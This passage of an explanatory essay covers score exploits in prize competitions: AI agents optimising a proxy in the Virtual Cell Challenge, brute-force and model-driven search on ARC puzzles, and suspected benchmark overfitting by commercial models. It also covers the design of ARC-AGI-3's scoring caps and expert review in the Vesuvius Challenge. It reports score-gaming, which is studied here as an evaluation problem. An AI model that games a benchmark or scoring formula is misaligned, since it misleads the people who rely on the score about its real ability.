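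The third version came from a disagreement on day 16, when a change raised the official score by 0.0115 but lowered the local one by 0.010. The agents traced this to the number of RNA molecules counted per cell, which was about 54,000 in the stem cells and 20,000 in the contest's cells. Higher counts mean less noise, and the official measures adjust for noise, so the same prediction scored differently. Randomly discarding counts from the stem cells until they matched the contest's cells gave the version with the highest correlation.

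For the final test, the team wanted to train on every public line, which left none for checking the result. In the fourth version, the agents therefore left out each of nine lines in turn, along with its close relatives. They used this version only to screen leading candidates, while the third version continued to guide the search.

The correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence for the proxy because later entries tended to be better on both scores. That trend raises the correlation even if the proxy is poor at comparing two similar entries. The team also checked whether both scores moved in the same direction from one entry to another. They did in 2 of 6 cases for the first version of the proxy and 7 of 10 for the last. One published method improved the results on all four local lines it was tested on but lowered the official score by 0.0054. The team also used official results to revise the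 proxy, so these results were not an independent test of it.

The largest gain came from fixing a fault that the agents had overlooked. The squared error had scored 0 in every entry because all of them were above the threshold, so the search had no signal of whether a change made the predicted sizes better or worse. The same floor had led people to ignore MAE in 2025. After the researcher pointed this out, the system added the raw error to its local goals. The next record raised the official score by 0.0448 and moved the team from 508th to 291st place. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpreting official results was the most useful human contribution, more so than suggesting methods.

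Over the whole campaign, the validation score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, and the team moved from 608th to 123rd of 1,458 teams. The campaign cost an estimated $7,703, of which $4,040 went to GPU computing and the rest to language models. Each 0.01-point increase cost about $170 over the first 56% of the gain and about $1,080 over the remainder.

On the final test, the entry scored 0.2199 and came 102nd of 807 teams. This put it in the top 12.6%, compared with the top 8.4% on validation. It ranked lower mainly because few of the weaker teams went on to the final. Its score fell by 0.014, close to the median drop of 0.012 among teams that had scored at least 0.2 on validation. Some of the drop may be due to choosing the best of many entries on the same three cell lines. But one of the final lines, from a brain tumour, was also much harder to predict, and silencing a gene in it typically changed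 102 others, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. The total scores alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

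## How prize competitions decide whether a high score deserves the money

The organisers of the first Virtual Cell Challenge paid the prizes they had promised for the highest scores, even though entrants had exploited the scoring formula. Other competitions try to avoid this by hiding more of the test, checking the winners' code or asking experts to judge the result.

### What an exploitable score costs

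A sponsor who offers $100,000 for a model of the cell gets little in return if the winner has mainly found a weakness in the scoring formula. The winning score can also mislead people outside the contest, who may take it as a sign of how far the field has come without looking at how the organisers calculated it.

Exploits put pressure on honest entrants too. If a month of good work raises a score by 2 points and a well-known exploit adds 10 in an afternoon, an entrant who refuses to use the exploit has little chance of winning. The harm depends on whether the exploit adds to real work or replaces it. Teams that enlarged their predictions in the Virtual Cell Challenge still needed some biology. But if every entry gave the same text in response to every prompt, like those that won on AlpacaEval, the ranking would only measure skill at exploiting the judge.

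### The ARC puzzles and brute-force search

The ARC Prize, which has no connection with the Arc Institute, is a yearly contest based on puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work it out and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to add a yellow square to each L-shape to make a two-by-two block. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

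Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, and the proxy for this is the share of hidden puzzles it solves. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why the puzzles were supposed to resist shortcuts. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers are useless, and it comes with only a handful of examples, too few for the usual statistical methods.

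The first contest, held on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the top two programs both relied on a list of handwritten grid operations. They tried sequences of these operations until one turned every example input into the right output. The runner-up had 50 operations and searched with a genetic algorithm. Fifty operations give 125,000 possible sequences of three steps and over 300 million of five, so a computer can test many short sequences without any understanding of the puzzle.

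The programs' answers were correct, so nobody had cheated. But the method was an exploit in the sense used here, because it raised the score without improving the ability to learn. The winner wrote that the solution didn't seem to bring anyone closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks).

A later analysis of all the 2020 entries found that 49% of the hidden puzzles had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force search, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concludes that a score of 49% was "technically achievable" with such methods that year. That conclusion is generous, because a combined program would have had to pick the right answer to each puzzle from hundreds of suggestions. But 49% seems a reasonable estimate of how many puzzles were vulnerable to brute-force search, since a whole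 grid is hard to get right by luck.

### Evolving a program for each puzzle

Language models later made this kind of search much more flexible. Jeremy Berman (2024), in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, describes an evolutionary method that set a record on a separate public leaderboard for systems with internet access. For each puzzle, it worked like this:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 250 short programs that were meant to turn the input grids into the output grids.
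2. A computer ran each program on the puzzle's examples. It ranked the programs by how many example grids they got completely right, and then by how many single cells.
3. The model received the best programs and wrote revised versions.
4. The process continued for up to four generations, or until a program got every example right. The two best programs then supplied the two answers that the rules allowed.

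Keeping only the highest-scoring programs could discard useful ideas. If 30 programs solve the first two examples and another solves only the third, the top ten will all fail the third. Berman therefore ran a second track that gave the model several programs at once, including at least one that solved each example where such a program existed.

The method generated up to 500 programs per puzzle and scored 53.6%, beating the previous record of 43%. A test on 60 puzzles left it unclear how much evolution contributed. Four generations of 50 programs solved 45 puzzles and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

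The score used in this search is also a proxy, because a program that stored the example outputs would get every example right and fail on the new grid. Still, the examples are a better check than most problems offer. Berman thought that solving the puzzles would not necessarily amount to AGI, because a system that depends on checking its guesses cannot make progress when nobody can say whether an argument is sound.

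### From harder puzzles to unfamiliar games

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version's puzzles. The top contest score fell from 53.5% in 2024 to 24% in 2025.

By the end of 2025, the organisers thought that AI companies' models were overfitting both versions, but couldn't tell whether this was happening "incidentally or intentionally" (ARC Prize, 2025). Part of the evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers. Its written reasoning used ARC's colours for them, green for 3 and magenta for 6, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The hidden puzzles were new but resembled the public ones, so a developer could get a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and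 train on them, millions of times over.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. The designers made the private games different from the 25 public ones and checked that random play would almost never complete a level beyond the introductory one. They also released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score means.

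The score now includes efficiency. For each level it is

level score = (actions a good human player needs / actions the AI needs)²

so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Two caps limit what an exploit can earn. If an AI finds a 2-action trick for a level that takes people 20 actions, the formula alone would give it 100 times the normal credit, but the first cap holds it only slightly above human level. The second cap depends on how many levels the AI finishes. In a five-level game, finishing only the first three can earn at most 40%, because later levels count for more. The caps don't prevent exploits, but they keep a single one from dominating the score.

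### Scores and set-ups in 2026

The contest results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 and the team Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3.

| Contest | Version | Winning score on the private test |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% |

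Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, so nobody could win by paying for more computing. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 87.5% on the first version in 2024, at a retail price of about $4,560 per puzzle.

The foundation also tests commercial models outside the contest, and their scores depend heavily on the software around them. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best of these models scored 0.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official set-up held its model back. The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with its provider's software, which carries reasoning from one move to the next. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

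The foundation uses a common set-up because software written for particular games can hide a model's weaknesses. In an early test, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's settings, by contrast, are useful for long tasks in general. A common set-up is fair for comparing models, but it can understate a model's abilities.

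### Whether the prize defeats its own test

In *The biggest mistake in AI research*, Hackett argues that the ARC Prize is a case of Goodhart's law. The 2024 winners trained a model on synthetic puzzles, cut its vocabulary to little more than what the grids require, and trained it again for each test puzzle. The 2025 winners mainly added more and better synthetic data. Chollet had defined intelligence as learning efficiently, but the prize paid for high scores, and the entrants built specialised puzzle solvers.

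Hackett also objects, more generally, that this can't be avoided. Developers can't build a system for a test they know nothing about, but whatever they know helps them prepare for it. An IQ test can work for people because nobody designed them to pass it, whereas a prize encourages engineers to design systems that pass its test.

The organisers accept part of this criticism and respond by replacing the test whenever AI systems catch up. They plan a fourth version for early 2027. They also argue that high scores have reflected real changes, since the first version showed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. After the 2026 results, they pointed out that AI systems had also proved major open problems in mathematics, which they think requires many of the same skills as the games.

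That is good evidence about the general models, but weaker evidence about systems built for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system, which scored 87.22 and 75.56 on the two public leaderboards. It did not train on the test games and had to work out their rules as it played. But reaching those scores also took a great deal of work on compressing an open-source model, managing memory and training on earlier attempts, so they measure both the system's ability to learn and its developers' engineering.

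Hackett is right that no published test can guarantee intelligence. But a test can still be informative for a while if preparing for it is harder than building a system that learns. How quickly systems have beaten ARC's versions suggests that this period is getting shorter.

### Expert readers in the Vesuvius Challenge

Some prizes can avoid a final numerical score. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum and turned them into brittle lumps of carbon. In 2023 the Vesuvius Challenge published X-ray scans of some of them and offered $700,000 for reading part of a scroll without opening it. Entrants had to recover four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85% of the characters legible.

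Nobody knew what the scroll contained, so there was no answer key. The ink is very hard to see in the scans, and entrants trained neural networks to detect it. This left the competition open to exploits, because a network that has learned what Greek letters look like can draw them where there is no ink, and its output may look more convincing than an accurate but patchy image.

The organisers asked entrants to explain how they had ruled out invented text. For later prizes, they also strongly discouraged networks with input patches more than half a millimetre wide. A patch within that limit is smaller than a letter, so the network has to detect the ink piece by piece, and any letters that emerge are much more likely to come from the scroll.

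Independent results provided another check. In 2023 Luke Farritor and Youssef Nader, working separately, found the same word, "purple", in the same part of a scroll. For the main prize, specialists in ancient papyri read the anonymised entries independently, while a technical team reran the code. Each specialist recovered the most text from the entry by Farritor, Nader and Julian Schilliger, which contained more than 2,000 characters. The team had used three different network designs, whose results supported one another.

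People can notice faults that nobody thought to write a rule against, as the engineers did when they saw solar panels floating in mid-air. In this contest, people could also judge something very close to the target, because the purpose was to produce text that scholars could read.

Expert review also has disadvantages. Few people can read such papyri, and the review took about a month, so entrants couldn't use it to guide a search through thousands of candidates. An expert who knows the language well may also fill in a damaged word with the one they expect, without good evidence. Having experts read the text separately reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because they may all expect the same word.

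Expert review works less well when experts can't judge an entry by inspecting it. A biologist can't look at 18,000 predicted changes in gene activity and tell whether they are right. Checking the predictions in the Virtual Cell Challenge would take another experiment.

### Comparing the rules

Each of the usual rules is good at blocking certain exploits and nearly useless against others.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it misses | Burden |
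|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test | Stored answers and overfitting to public examples | Flaws in the score that work on any data | Organisers need new material, and outsiders can't check it |
| Submission limit | Working out hidden answers from many scores | Exploits that entrants develop on their own data | Honest entrants get less feedback |
| Code release and reproduction | Hidden human help, tampering and lucky runs | Exploits that work every time | Some companies stay away, and reruns take time and computing |
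| Several measures | Gains on one quality at the expense of another | Flaws that the measures share | The result is harder to interpret, and more scores leak more about the test |
| Expert review | Visible faults that nobody anticipated | Convincing fakes and invisible faults | Review is slow, costly and partly subjective |
| Bounty for reporting exploits | Flaws that entrants would otherwise keep secret | Flaws that nobody finds or reports | Organisers must check reports and may have to change the score mid-contest |

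Some burdens depend on how the competition is run. For example, a leaderboard that uses the Ladder can allow more submissions because it reports only clear improvements. Additional measures are harder to exploit if organisers announce them late, as with the Generalist Prize.

Code release is most useful before the prize is paid. ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their code before they receive an official private score. Entrants who wait until the end to publish keep good ideas to themselves for months, so in 2026 the contest also paid for [early sharing](#) during the ARC-AGI-3 competition.

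ARC Prize (2026) gave the top award in the first of these milestone prizes to Tufa Labs. Tufa Labs published its method in the summer and still won the contest in December.

A bounty for reporting an exploit has to be worth more to an entrant than the chance of winning the prize with it. An entrant who thinks an exploit has a 20% chance of winning $100,000 would want more than $20,000 to report it, but would accept less if other entrants were likely to find the same flaw and report it first. Even a bounty of around $20,000 would cost less than paying the full prize for an exploit, and it would give organisers time to repair the score.

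### Making broad improvement the best strategy

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask how an organiser can encourage developers to improve abilities that the test doesn't cover. They treat testing as a game in which the organiser announces how the test will work, the developer decides what to improve, and the organiser then runs the test. The organiser knows only some of the abilities that matter, and the developer may know of others.

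If the organiser publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by concentrating on those tasks. Provably, no such list can guarantee the best result for society when important tasks are missing from it. The organiser can instead keep the tasks secret and draw one at random. A developer who doesn't know what the organiser can test then has to prepare for everything that might come up.

The content feed in the earlier example has four equally important features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the organiser can measure only two of them.

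| What the developer believes | Tested features | Other features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two tested features can come up | 7.1 each | 0 each | 3.5 |
| Each tested feature has a 40% chance, each other one 10% | 6.9 each | 1.7 each | 4.3 |
| All four are equally likely | 5 each | 5 each | 5.0 |

In the last row, the developer improves two features that the organiser cannot measure, but this depends entirely on which features the developer believes the organiser can measure. If the developer guesses correctly, secrecy achieves nothing.

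Repeated tests gradually give the answer away. If developers see which tasks came up, the guaranteed limit on the harm grows in proportion to

m / (m + N)

where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks and ten revealed per round, this is 20% of its maximum after ten rounds and 71% after 100. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak, but a score based on fewer tasks is noisier, and in a prize contest that means more luck in deciding the winner.

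Truong and colleagues recommend that organisers keep looking for skills their tasks miss and add tasks to test them. In a simulation based on 400 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the organiser at first tested only four of eight skills. The harm kept growing unless the organiser added new kinds of tasks. When it did, the harm rose at first and then declined, and it stayed lower when the organiser corrected the gaps faster.

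The theory supports ARC's move to private games unlike the public ones, and its practice of replacing the test. But adding new tasks takes work, and according to the paper, the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secrecy also makes public scrutiny harder. Organisers can reduce that problem by hiding the tasks but publishing the scoring code, since entrants found many of the faults in the Virtual Cell Challenge's formula.

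### Whether to pay for an exploit that broke no rule

Organizers face a harder decision when an entrant submitted only what the rules allowed but got the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the formula than when an entrant tampered with the scoring software or stole the answers.

The main argument for paying is that the rules are a promise. Entrants may have spent months on a contest because of those rules. The organisers chose the score and could have tested it first. If organisers can refuse a winner afterwards, the result depends partly on whom they like. They may also disagree with entrants about what counts as an exploit. The team that came third in the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, for example, did not regard scaling as a hack.

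The argument against paying for an exploit is that everyone knew what the prize was for. Entrants who worked on the stated goal also relied on the organisers, and they lose money to someone who ignored that goal. Paying for exploits also encourages entrants to start the next contest by looking for flaws in the score.

Organisers can also reserve the right to refuse a prize, which puts the refusal within the rules. ARC Prize awards its prizes at its "sole discretion" and in line with the "spirit of the prize". The rules of an earlier ARC Prize contest, a preview of ARC-AGI-3, allowed the organisers to exclude an agent from the private test if they believed it was overfitted to the public games. This discretion protects the prize but gives entrants little idea of which solutions will be refused. It can also work in entrants' favour. The published rules offered a $150,000 bonus to the first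 eligible solution to reach 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but according to Faisal, the four teams that passed this mark shared it.

Competitions can also divide the money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set aside $275,000 for the highest scores and another $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges marked on six criteria. An entrant could still win the first sum with an exploit, but would have to explain it openly to win the second.

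If a contest promises money for the score alone, the case for paying is stronger, because the organisers were in the best position to find the flaw in the scoring function and entrants had no other standard to follow. Organisers who want to refuse exploits can say so before the contest opens, name the judges, and describe the checks a winner has to pass, such as a second measure or a new experiment. Entrants can then decide whether to enter.
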